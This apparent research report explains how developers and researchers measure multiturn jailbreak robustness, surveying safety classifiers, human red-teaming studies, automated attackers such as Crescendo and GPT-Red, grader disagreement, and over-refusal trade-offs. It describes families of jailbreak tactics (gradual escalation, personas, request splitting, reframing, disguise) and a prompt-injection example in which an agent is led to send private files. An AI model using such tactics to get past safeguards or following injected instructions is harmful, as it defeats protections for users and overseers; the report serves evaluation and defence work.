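# Measuring multiturn jailbreak robustness without production classifiers, and comparing it across model generations

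## Trained refusals, safety classifiers and jailbreaks spread over many turns

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model give harmful help that its safety training teaches it to refuse. It can be a single message or, in a multiturn jailbreak, a series of messages that build on the model's replies. Companies that develop large models test how well each new model resists multiturn jailbreaks and publish some of the results in its system card, a safety report released with the model. OpenAI runs its published multiturn test on the trained model alone, with the public product's safety classifiers switched off. Interpreting such a test requires knowing where a model's refusals come from and what other safeguards can keep a harmful answer from reaching the user.

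### What safety training teaches

A model trained only to predict text and follow instructions will help with a dangerous request about as readily as with a recipe. In safety training, developers give the model many risky requests and reward the answers they want, which builds a tendency to refuse into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The model generates these refusals itself, without a separate program checking the request.

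According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the biological part of this training for Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, uses synthetic examples, examples from real traffic and mixtures of the two. OpenAI seeds these from threat scenarios. The training also includes adversarial examples, which pair jailbreak attempts with the safe behaviour the model should show.

Developers often don't want a flat refusal. OpenAI scores "safe completion", which measures whether the reply and any actions stay within its policies and so allows a partial answer. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives an example from the recommendations of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models: a model should be able to explain how an organisation defends itself against a cyberattack while withholding instructions for carrying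 one out. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusal rates but would not help the people who most needed an answer.

The opposite error is over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request, and reducing one error can increase the other. On OpenAI's biology prompts, Astra scored 0.998 for safety on the severe cases, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score for not over-refusing on the benign prompts fell slightly, from 0.989 to 0.978. A jailbreak score needs an over-refusal score beside it because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. For this reason, *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the model-benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index that credits models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

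### The layers around the model

ChatGPT and Claude surround the trained model with further safeguards. Any one safeguard will sometimes fail, so the aim is to make an attacker get past several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this by its usual name, defence in depth, and concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model.

The most important safety layer for this report is the production classifier, a detector separate from the model's trained refusals that screens inputs, outputs or internal activations. In the simplest arrangement, one classifier checks the user's messages, another checks the model's responses, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the company's first generation of classifiers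 in place. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that had beaten the model's own training. They also required 23.7% more compute and made the product slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions.

That first design judged inputs and outputs separately, and attackers found ways to make each look innocent on its own, a weakness that is relevant to conversations. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the output in the context of the input. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The new classifier needed 50% more computation, so Anthropic put a filter that used less computation in front of it.

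The lightweight filter in the final version works on activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it produces each word. A small detector can pick up activation patterns associated with harmful content, and it needs almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. OpenAI added a similar layer with the model family described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text streaming to the user and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains and tunes new classifiers for each one. A new product generation can therefore change both the model and the classifiers at the same time.

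OpenAI also scans messages for biology and cybersecurity content in two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on either subject, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the response. The GPT-5.6 version of this system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Because about one in five of these cybersecurity cases got through, the classifiers are not a substitute for a model that refuses.

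Other safeguards act after the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a step in which Claude answers and then receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Enforcement can also target accounts. OpenAI can send an account that crosses its risk thresholds to closer review, some of it by people, and can restrict, suspend or ban it. Repeated attempts are one of the signals, so a real attacker who keeps probing may lose the account, a risk that an attacker in a laboratory test doesn't face.

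A model-only evaluation tests the trained model with production classifiers and other system-level safeguards switched off, while a full-system evaluation tests the model together with the safeguards that users face. Developers run model-only evaluations to see what the training itself has achieved, which the product can hide. When Anthropic restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it set up the product to send requests blocked by the cyber classifiers to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who attacks Fable 5 through the public product may therefore end up grading a reply from Opus 4.8.

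The meaning of "jailbreak" varies slightly with the kind of test. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, uses it for unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards in general, including classifiers. OpenAI uses it for prompts that circumvent the model's refusal training. Only the narrower definition fits an evaluation of the model alone, because no classifiers are involved.

### One message and a whole conversation

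In a single-turn attack, the attacker's one message has to contain the aim, even if it is disguised. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5 that "multiturn" means several rounds of prompt and response within one conversation. With several rounds, an attacker can pursue an aim that no single message contains.

Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to discuss a detective novel but never reveal the murderer. In the first turn, a reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. A single-turn test would stop there and record a success.

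The reader stays and spends the next six turns asking about the setting, the minor characters and the order of events, without asking for the name. The chatbot answers each question, as the publisher would want it to. By turn eight, its answers have together ruled out all but two suspects, and the reader asks a small factual question about one of them. The answer would be unremarkable at any other point in the conversation, but here it gives away the ending.

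The refusal at turn one showed that the chatbot declines the direct question. It did not test whether the model can detect what its answers amount to when combined. A language model processes the whole conversation so far each time it replies, and by turn eight that conversation includes six of its own helpful answers, followed by a request that looks nothing like the ones it was trained to refuse. The user has also had seven replies to learn from and could choose each question based on the last answer.

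A longer conversation can also help the model recognize harmful intent. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intent, but the intent can become clear from the conversation as a whole. These conversations imitate ambiguous real users and are not jailbreaks as such, though they have the same structure. A model that considers the whole conversation has more evidence at turn eight than at turn one, and might rightly decline a question it would have answered at the start.

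Early refusals have been a poor guide to how a model behaves later in a conversation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a technique called Crescendo, which moved from innocuous questions towards restricted content and could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges (Kumari, *Explained*). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built multiturn tests around three kinds of fraud and found that splitting a request into benign-seeming queries drew out more assistance, although the models still gave only minimal practical help with complex crime. In 2026, American government investigators tested four consumer chatbots, all of which refused at first but gave way in under twelve hours, according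 to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. The investigators used several techniques on finished products, so their results do not show how much of the failure came from the models and how much from the layers around them.

### Attackers, graders and success rates

To turn any of this into a number, a developer needs a supply of attacks and a way of judging the replies.

The simplest source of attacks is a static attack set, a fixed list of adversarial prompts that the tester replays unchanged against each model. Anyone who has the list can repeat the test. OpenAI's static set consists of prompts that other models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. A fixed list suits single messages better than conversations, because each scripted message after the first was written for a reply that the model under test may never give. When the model replies differently, the exchange soon stops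 making sense.

Multiturn tests therefore tend to use an adaptive attacker, a person or model that adjusts each message to the target's replies. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user, so that the conversation can take a different course each time. This is much closer to what a determined human does, but two models in the same test will not face the same messages, because each model's replies affect what the attacker sends next.

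The grader is the person or model that decides whether a reply gave harmful help. It is usually a model, because there are thousands of conversations to read. Anthropic has described using its own models to grade Claude's responses, supplemented by human review. OpenAI's graders consider whether a response could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. This is a better test than whether the response contains a refusal, since a reply can open with an apology and then provide all the harmful help requested. Model graders do get such cases wrong, and may pass a response because it carries a warning even though the harmful information follows. Anthropic fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation, even if its other replies are good.

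The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain harmful help, so lower is better. If a grader finds harmful help in 40 of 500 attacks, the rate is 8%. OpenAI instead reports how often the model resists, so higher is better. Its multiturn score also depends on the attacker budget, which is the number of attempts an attacker may make.

A success rate counts jailbreaks but doesn't measure how much damage each could do. A model could fall to fewer attacks than its predecessor but be vulnerable to a more harmful one. Severity scales are meant to capture this difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a draft scale in November 2026. It rates a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

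### Prompt injection is a different problem

The user seeks harmful help in a jailbreak, but is usually the victim in a prompt injection. For example, someone asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, the page contains text instructing the agent to send private files elsewhere, and the agent does so. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" for cases where users try to override the instructions of the developer whose product they are using. Those cases concern whose instructions take priority, and the request itself may be harmless.

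System cards report jailbreak and prompt injection results close together, and the two are easy to mix up. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra. Those figures measure how well agents resist being hijacked, and jailbreak robustness can't be inferred from them. Prompt injection needs its own tests and defences, and the following chapters do not cover it.

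### The question

OpenAI calls Astra its most robust frontier model to date on both its static and multiturn jailbreak tests. Two months earlier, when it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its multiturn results as "directional rather than definitive" and said it was still changing the evaluation. Anthropic makes similar claims about its own models, and its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

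A new model that scores better than the last may be harder to jailbreak. The score could also have risen because the model had seen the attackers in training, because the grader changed, or because the model refuses more requests of all kinds.

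## How human red-teamers build multiturn jailbreaks

Red-teamers attack a system so that its owners can find and fix its weaknesses. They were building multiturn jailbreaks by hand before software could do it well. An often-cited 2024 study of their work found that long conversations could break defences that had withstood single messages.

### Trying, reading the refusal and trying again

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it out of curiosity and for fun. They worked by hand and shared what they found on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, where others adapted it. The researchers describe an "alchemist mindset", in which people experiment without a settled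 theory of why anything works. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques in the interviews.

Formal red-teaming starts with a harmful goal, which must be specific enough for a second person to judge whether the model delivered it. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that the choice of goals determines what counts as harm in a test. The practitioners tended to overlook who the user was, the context, and whether the harm would come from one message or a longer exchange.

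*SoK* (2026), a survey of multiturn jailbreaks, models them as a loop in which the attacker updates a strategy, sends a message and has the reply judged, until a reply scores high enough or the turns run out. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists the attacker's decisions: what to send, how to use the model's earlier answers, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop. In a single-message attack, the attacker spends most of the effort on wording.

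Much of the skill lies in interpreting refusals. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked commercial red-teamers working for Scale AI about the experimental defences they had attacked. One defence produced gibberish whenever a reply came near a forbidden subject. The conversation was useless from then on, so the red-teamers went back to an earlier point or started again. Another cut its replies short and then refused even harmless questions. A third could refuse but become helpful again a few messages later, so it was worth persisting.

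Finally, someone else has to check the result, because a red-teamer can easily mistake a partial or irrelevant answer for a success. Human review still leaves some doubt. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved, it rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence.

### The main families of tactics

Researchers divide the tactics up differently, and one conversation often mixes several. The broad families, with the weakness in safety training that each exposes, are:

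- Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps, which exposes refusal training that used mostly short, single-turn conversations.
- Personas and fictional settings ask the model to answer as a character or within a story, which sets its training to follow the user's instructions against its training to refuse.
- Splitting a request spreads it over messages that look harmless separately, which exposes a model that judges each message without adding them up.
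- Reframing after a refusal presents the same request with a new purpose or context, which exposes refusals that depend on how a request is presented more than on what the answer would make possible.
- Disguise hides the harmful terms behind codes, substitutes or clutter, which exposes the gap between the forms of language a model can read and the forms its safety training covered.

Plain persistence also works. Scale's red-teamers gave each successful jailbreak one main label, and "direct request" was the most common label against the defence that produced gibberish, with 40 of 124 successes. Some of those 40 may also have used other tactics, because the label records only the main one.

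### Scale AI's study

The vast majority of the red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study, published in August 2024, had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six people tested each defence. They used a chat window and could not see the model's internals, but they could choose between three settings for the randomness of its answers.

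Red-teamers targeted 240 "behaviours" from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests that includes misinformation, harassment, cybercrime and chemical and biological harm. A red-teamer had 30 minutes for each behaviour. If the model gave only part of the harmful answer, a second red-teamer tried without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then checked any attempt that the red-teamer rated a full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried and a second reviewer checked that attempt. Finally, GPT-4o checked the successes that people had approved, and could reject them but not add new ones. Each behaviour could take up to three attempts and 90 minutes.

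The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. Before releasing it, Li and colleagues told the developers of the defences about their findings and removed the models' answers and any jailbreaks with sensitive or export-controlled information.

All four defences were modified versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. RR and CYGNET use "circuit breaking", which disrupts the model's internal activations when they would lead to harmful output. LAT trains the model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. DERTA trains the model to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer. Li and colleagues added no filters or guard models, so their test was close to a model-only evaluation.

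For comparison, they used six automated single-turn attacks. They also calculated a combined score, which counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six succeeded. The table gives attack success rates on the 240 behaviours.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
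| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) |

Li and colleagues summarise this as human success above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. That fits LAT and CYGNET, but against RR people succeeded about half the time. The automated attacks already did well against DERTA, where humans led all six combined by about 20 percentage points, compared with 65 points for LAT.

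The CYGNET figures need further caution. CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan AI, and Li and colleagues took its zeros for the automated attacks from the developers' paper instead of running the attacks themselves. The developers may have given the model different instructions. CYGNET's website ends a conversation when the circuit breaker detects harmful content, but the API that the red-teamers used lets it continue. The 70.4% counts only jailbreaks that came before the circuit breaker tripped. Including later ones would raise it to 77.5%.

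A separate experiment tested "unlearning", which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to recover the knowledge within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, and the six automated attacks combined recovered 25.6%. Li and colleagues advise against comparing this experiment with the one on HarmBench, which used different questions and grading. With that caveat, the red-teamers' success rate was lower than every human result on HarmBench except the one for RR, which it roughly matched, even though they had far more time.

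Later work showed that the low automated scores in 2024 partly reflected weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrote its attack prompts in response to scores. It reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, the technique behind RR and CYGNET. Other researchers have since built automated attackers that hold whole conversations, and *AMT-X* (2026) credits several of them with narrowing the gap to humans.

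### Turns, skill or effort?

The 2024 comparison varied several things at once. The human attackers had many turns, could adapt to each reply and had up to 90 minutes per behaviour, while the automated attackers had one turn and ran on their default settings. Li and colleagues did not test people restricted to one message or software that could hold a conversation. They left out the automated version of Microsoft's Crescendo because its code wasn't yet available. They report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn. But red-teamers who are free to continue a conversation will often do so, and some of those jailbreaks might have worked in a single message.

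Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, isolated the effect of splitting a request over several turns. They disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent each one both as a single message and in pieces over several turns. They kept the content nearly identical and did not adapt it to the models' replies. Across 382 hand-labelled cases on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and split ones 24.1%.

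The difference is small on average but large for some models. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked when split also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message. This is partly because GPT-3.5 often couldn't follow the attack. It understood 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the split versions, compared with 93.5% and 87.1% for Claude 3 Opus. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the attacks that the models had understood, the success rates rose to 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones. A weak model can therefore look robust because it doesn't understand the attacks, and a more capable successor may lose that protection.

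These figures are rough. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once, and 382 cases over eight models is about 48 per model, so the percentages for Claude 3 Opus probably describe about a dozen successes. They also counted an apparent attempt to answer as a jailbreak, even if the answer wasn't harmful. The study shows that the format can matter a lot for a particular model, but it is too small to measure how much.

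In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) packed the user's messages from each of Scale's 537 conversations into a single prompt, using three layouts. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the three single-message versions between 68.2% and 85.8%. On Llama-3-70B, the conversations succeeded 67.0% of the time, slightly more often than any of the single-message versions, which ranged from 59.2% to 63.1%. The paper's largest advantage for single messages, 17.5 percentage points, comes from taking the best of the three versions for each conversation, which gives the single-message attacker three tries and the multiturn attacker one.

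On GPT-4o-mini, conversations and single messages succeeded about equally often, but 31.7% of the conversations received the highest harmfulness score, compared with 22.9% of single messages in the best of the three layouts. Some tactics, such as continuing from a refusal, seemed to need the back-and-forth. More importantly, the single messages were assembled from live conversations in which the red-teamers could see what worked, so they still benefit from what the red-teamers learned over several turns.

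Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single messages with the same harmful aims, but a different program wrote the single messages, so the writing may explain some of the difference. A multiturn test can also record mostly single-turn failures. In *ADVERSA* (2026), which allowed up to ten rounds, four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them at the first message. In the other jailbreak, the attacker met a refusal, reframed the request and succeeded.

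Skill and effort are hard to separate. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. It tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but it shows how the method of counting affects a comparison between people and software. In the 29 scenarios attacked by both people and an automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored lower than the search. Pooling many people's attempts made human attackers look far stronger than a typical participant was. Scale's method pooled at most three people per behaviour, so the effect there should be much smaller, though in the same direction.

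In Scale's study, human red-teamers and automated attacks each had some advantages over the other. The red-teamers had a time limit but could send any number of messages, whereas the automated attacks had limits on steps or computation. However, two of the six automated attacks could use the model's weights and gradients, which the red-teamers could not see.

On this evidence, spreading the same words over several messages explains only a small part of the gap Scale found. Most of the gap probably exists because the human red-teamers could read each reply and adapt to it, and because the automated attacks they were compared with were weak by later standards. Multiple turns still matter, because they give a red-teamer replies to adapt to.

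### The limits of human testing

Human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing, according to Li and colleagues. Testing four defences on 240 behaviours each requires 960 first attempts. At 30 minutes each, these could take up to 480 hours, not counting second attempts or reviews. A real attacker may care about only one harmful goal and could spend much longer on it than any tester did.

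The results also depend on who does the testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found that some crowdworkers filled in one template over and over because their pay depended on the number of tasks they completed. Scale hired experts and trained them all the same way, but the group changed during the project and its members' skill varied. Some red-teamers worked on several defences and compared them in their comments, so they applied what they had learned on earlier defences to later ones.

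This makes it difficult to compare one model with the next. A change in the score may reflect different people if a developer hires new red-teamers for each model, or more practice if it keeps the same ones. The developer could replay the old conversations, but they then become a static attack set. All of Scale's 537 conversations had succeeded against the model they were written for, but when Ha and colleagues replayed them against four other models, between 67.0% and 88.5% worked. Li and colleagues also suggested using their dataset to train automated multiturn attackers.

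## Automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies

An automated attacker is a language model that converses with the target model in place of a human red-teamer. Unlike a replayed script, it can adapt to the target's replies, and a developer can run it against an old model and a new one under the same limits. The score still depends heavily on the test setup.

### The test loop

Automated tests follow the same loop as human red-teaming. An attacker model receives a harmful goal, often from HarmBench, and keeps revising its plan and sending messages until it succeeds or reaches a turn limit. A grader then scores the conversation.

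*MT-JailBench* writes one turn of this loop as r<sub>t</sub> = M(q<sub>t</sub> | H<sub>t−1</sub>). At turn t, the target model M produces its reply r from the attacker's message q and the history H of all earlier messages and replies. Because the attacker also works from this history, a second run of the same attack procedure produces different messages.

In many designs, the grader's scores also help determine during the conversation whether the attacker continues, retries, starts again or stops. The grader's mistakes can then affect the attack as well as the final count. If it wrongly scores turn three as a success, the attack may end before the target has faced anything difficult.

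The usual reference point for these attackers is Crescendo, a technique that Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft published in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal, and keeps referring back to the target's replies along the way. People can do this by hand, and there is also an automated version in which one model writes the messages and another scores the replies.

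### Settings that change the score

*MT-JailBench* ran Crescendo and four later attack programs on 159 HarmBench goals. In the first round, each program used its own grader and its original budget of up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the second, every program had at most ten exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. The paper also recounted the results, accepting a jailbreak only if three different graders agreed. The table gives attack success rates against GPT-5.

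| Attack program | Original budget, own grader | Limited budget, own grader | Original budget, three graders agree | Limited budget, three graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

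With its original settings, Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo, but it was less effective when both used the same settings. Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success fell only slightly with the smaller budget, but most of it disappeared when three graders had to agree. The target was GPT-5 throughout, so a developer who changed the budget or the grader between two model releases could report a large gain in robustness even if the newer model were no more robust.

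None of these columns gives GPT-5's true rate. Requiring three graders to agree probably excludes some real jailbreaks along with the false ones. *MT-JailBench* also warns that its results for closed models may include the effects of safeguards outside the models, so this was not a clean test of the model alone.

Results also depend on the attacker model. *ADVERSA* notes that its attacker's training limited how well it could carry a strategy across several turns, so a target that held out to the last round may not have faced much pressure. An attacker with safety training may refuse to write the messages or drift away from its goal. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tests a weaker and a stronger Mistral attacker with the same grader, to separate the attacker's ability from the grading. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows every multiturn method one attempt per goal, with up to five turns,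 and gives single-turn methods roughly the same number of calls to the target.

*ADVERSA* suggests that safety training may also interfere with a grader model's judgement of harmful text. It recommends using three graders and recording where they disagree. Disagreement often means that a reply is borderline or a scoring rule is unclear, and averaging the scores would hide it.

### How a conversation changes the model's activations

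*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) investigates why Crescendo works by examining a model's internal representations. It compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its RR version, which was trained with the circuit-breaker defence that Scale's red-teamers had also attacked. Two of the researchers, Russinovich and Salem, had helped create Crescendo.

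Automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the version trained with circuit breakers (RR). The defence's developers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated grader's judgements did not always match their definition of success, so the Crescendo figures are approximate. For their closer analysis, they ran five attacks by hand and checked each one themselves.

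The researchers kept the final harmful reply in each conversation word for word and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The model processed the reply first with only the last question before it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on up to the full conversation. Each time, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the words of the reply. The study therefore measured how the model represented the same harmful text in different contexts, but did not directly measure how it represented the requests.

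To interpret the activations, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes correctly labelled over 99% of the words in held-out single-turn examples. In the Crescendo replies, they labelled fewer words harmful as the preceding conversation grew longer. In four of the five conversations, adding one earlier exchange caused most of the change. With the full conversation included, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to those of the harmless examples.

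Three further experiments tested which part of the conversation was responsible:

- When the researchers hid the model's own earlier replies, the probes labelled more of the final reply harmful in some conversations, but in others it made little difference.
- When they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the harmful content, the harmful share rose every time.
- When they pasted the entire conversation into a single user message, the results were almost identical to those for the real conversation.

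The model's earlier replies therefore contributed in some cases, but avoiding an openly harmful request seems to have mattered more consistently. It made almost no difference whether the model or the user appeared to have written the earlier answers. This fits Ha and colleagues' finding that a conversation packed into one message often still works as an attack.

The training behind the RR defence helps explain why it missed these attacks. On harmful examples, the training penalises any similarity between the model's new activations and those of the original model, so that harmful text no longer produces the activations needed to continue it. It preserves the original activations on harmless examples. The harmful examples were single exchanges, and the activations at the end of a Crescendo conversation resemble those from the harmless set, which the defence does not disrupt. A production classifier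 that reads activations could miss the same attacks if its developers trained it only on single messages.

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but their evidence comes from only five successful attacks on two versions of one small model. The probes were trained on single exchanges, so they may have detected some difference between long and short conversations other than harmfulness. Comparing the results with those from long harmless conversations and failed attacks would help settle this.

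### Measuring variety in MultiBreak and MTJ-Bench

A model can resist one style of attack and be vulnerable to another, so a benchmark needs varied attacks. A large number of conversations does not guarantee variety. The RedQueen dataset's 56,000 conversations were made by putting 1,400 harmful goals into 40 templates. *MultiBreak* removed near-duplicate goals from RedQueen, which left 656. Scale's 537 human jailbreaks covered 406 distinct goals.

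*MultiBreak* has 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct goals in 26 categories of harm. The researchers collected goals from 14 existing datasets and used a text-similarity model to remove near-duplicates. Language models then wrote conversations for these goals over several rounds. The researchers removed each goal from the pool once it produced a successful conversation, which stopped the process from repeating its easiest successes. An automatic check also discarded conversations that drifted from the original goal. Most of these checks concern what the attacks ask for, so they are better evidence of varied goals than of varied tactics.

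*MultiBreak* is a static set of multiturn attacks because its messages are fixed, although the researchers checked that the conversations stay coherent.

*MultiBreak*'s results depend on the grader. On a small DeepSeek model, Meta's Llama Guard scored 83.3% of its first attempts as jailbreaks, 54 percentage points more than for the next-best dataset. When GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, the rate was 26.6% and the lead was about three points. *MultiBreak* used both graders to choose which conversations to keep, which probably favours it in comparisons with older datasets. With two newer graders, an older dataset had a higher jailbreak rate on Llama-3.1-8B.

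People also labelled a sample of the replies. For the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard agreed with them 77.2% of the time and the GPT grader only 13.4%, although Llama Guard flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT grader agreed with people 91.3% of the time and Llama Guard 79.2%. This is a serious problem for comparisons between models, because even the same grader may be more accurate for one generation than for another, and the difference can look like a change in robustness.

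In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a jailbreak succeeds. Their benchmark, MTJ-Bench, opens the conversation with an automated single-turn attack and follows it with further harmful questions. They tested 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet with four opening attacks on HarmBench's 320 test questions.

Some of the follow-ups that Yang and colleagues used related to the model's first answer. They wrote these in advance by sorting the HarmBench requests into six styles, such as code or step-by-step instructions, and writing 11 follow-ups for each style that were general enough to suit almost any answer. After a successful opening, the models gave harmful answers to 53% to 65% of these follow-ups on average, depending on the opening attack, while Claude 3 Sonnet did so for 10% to 18%. An evaluation that stops at the first harmful reply can therefore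 miss much of the help that a persistent user would get.

Other follow-ups were about unrelated harms, and Yang and colleagues asked these whether or not the opening attack had worked. Models answered between 20% and 29% of them on average. About 9% to 12% of all the questions failed as openings but got a harmful answer at this stage. Some of that gain may come from repetition, since there were ten follow-ups for every opening question, which gave models many more chances to answer. The models are also old, and the first draft of the paper dates from June 2024. MTJ-Bench is useful mainly for its design, which separates getting past a refusal from what the model does afterwards.

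### Turning red-team findings into repeatable attackers

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red-teaming as mostly manual. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists automated evaluations among the possible later uses of human red-teamers' findings.

A developer first identifies the kind of approach a red-teamer used. An attacker model can then use that approach to pursue other goals, adapting it to each target's replies. If the developer keeps the attacker, goals, limits and grader the same, it can run the same test on every new model. OpenAI's multiturn attackers come from internal red-teaming exercises, but its description of the test omits how it built them and how many turns they have.

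OpenAI has published more about GPT-Red, its strongest automated red-teamer, which it trained mainly for prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-play in which an attacker and a group of defender models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting and for completing their original task, which discourages them from refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

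In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more variety. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, then took the attacks that had worked on one defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

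GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks, some of them multiturn, in which the attacker steered an ordinary conversation towards forbidden help. The reward depended on how close the reply came to the most harmful possible answer. Two filters kept the attacker from earning the reward too easily. The first rejected attacks that already contained the harmful material and asked for it in another form, such as a translation, because the reply would contain no new information for the user. The second rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible user conversation.

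Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red was trained less on multiturn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks than on prompt injection. Its best-known results are for prompt injection, so they do not measure how well it would conduct a long jailbreak conversation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two kinds of follow-up testing for GPT-6 Astra. Regression tests check whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still work, and new rounds with the latest internal attackers look for weaknesses that the older attacks would miss. Results from the new rounds are harder to compare across generations if the attacker has improved since the last model.

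### Why developers hold attackers out of training

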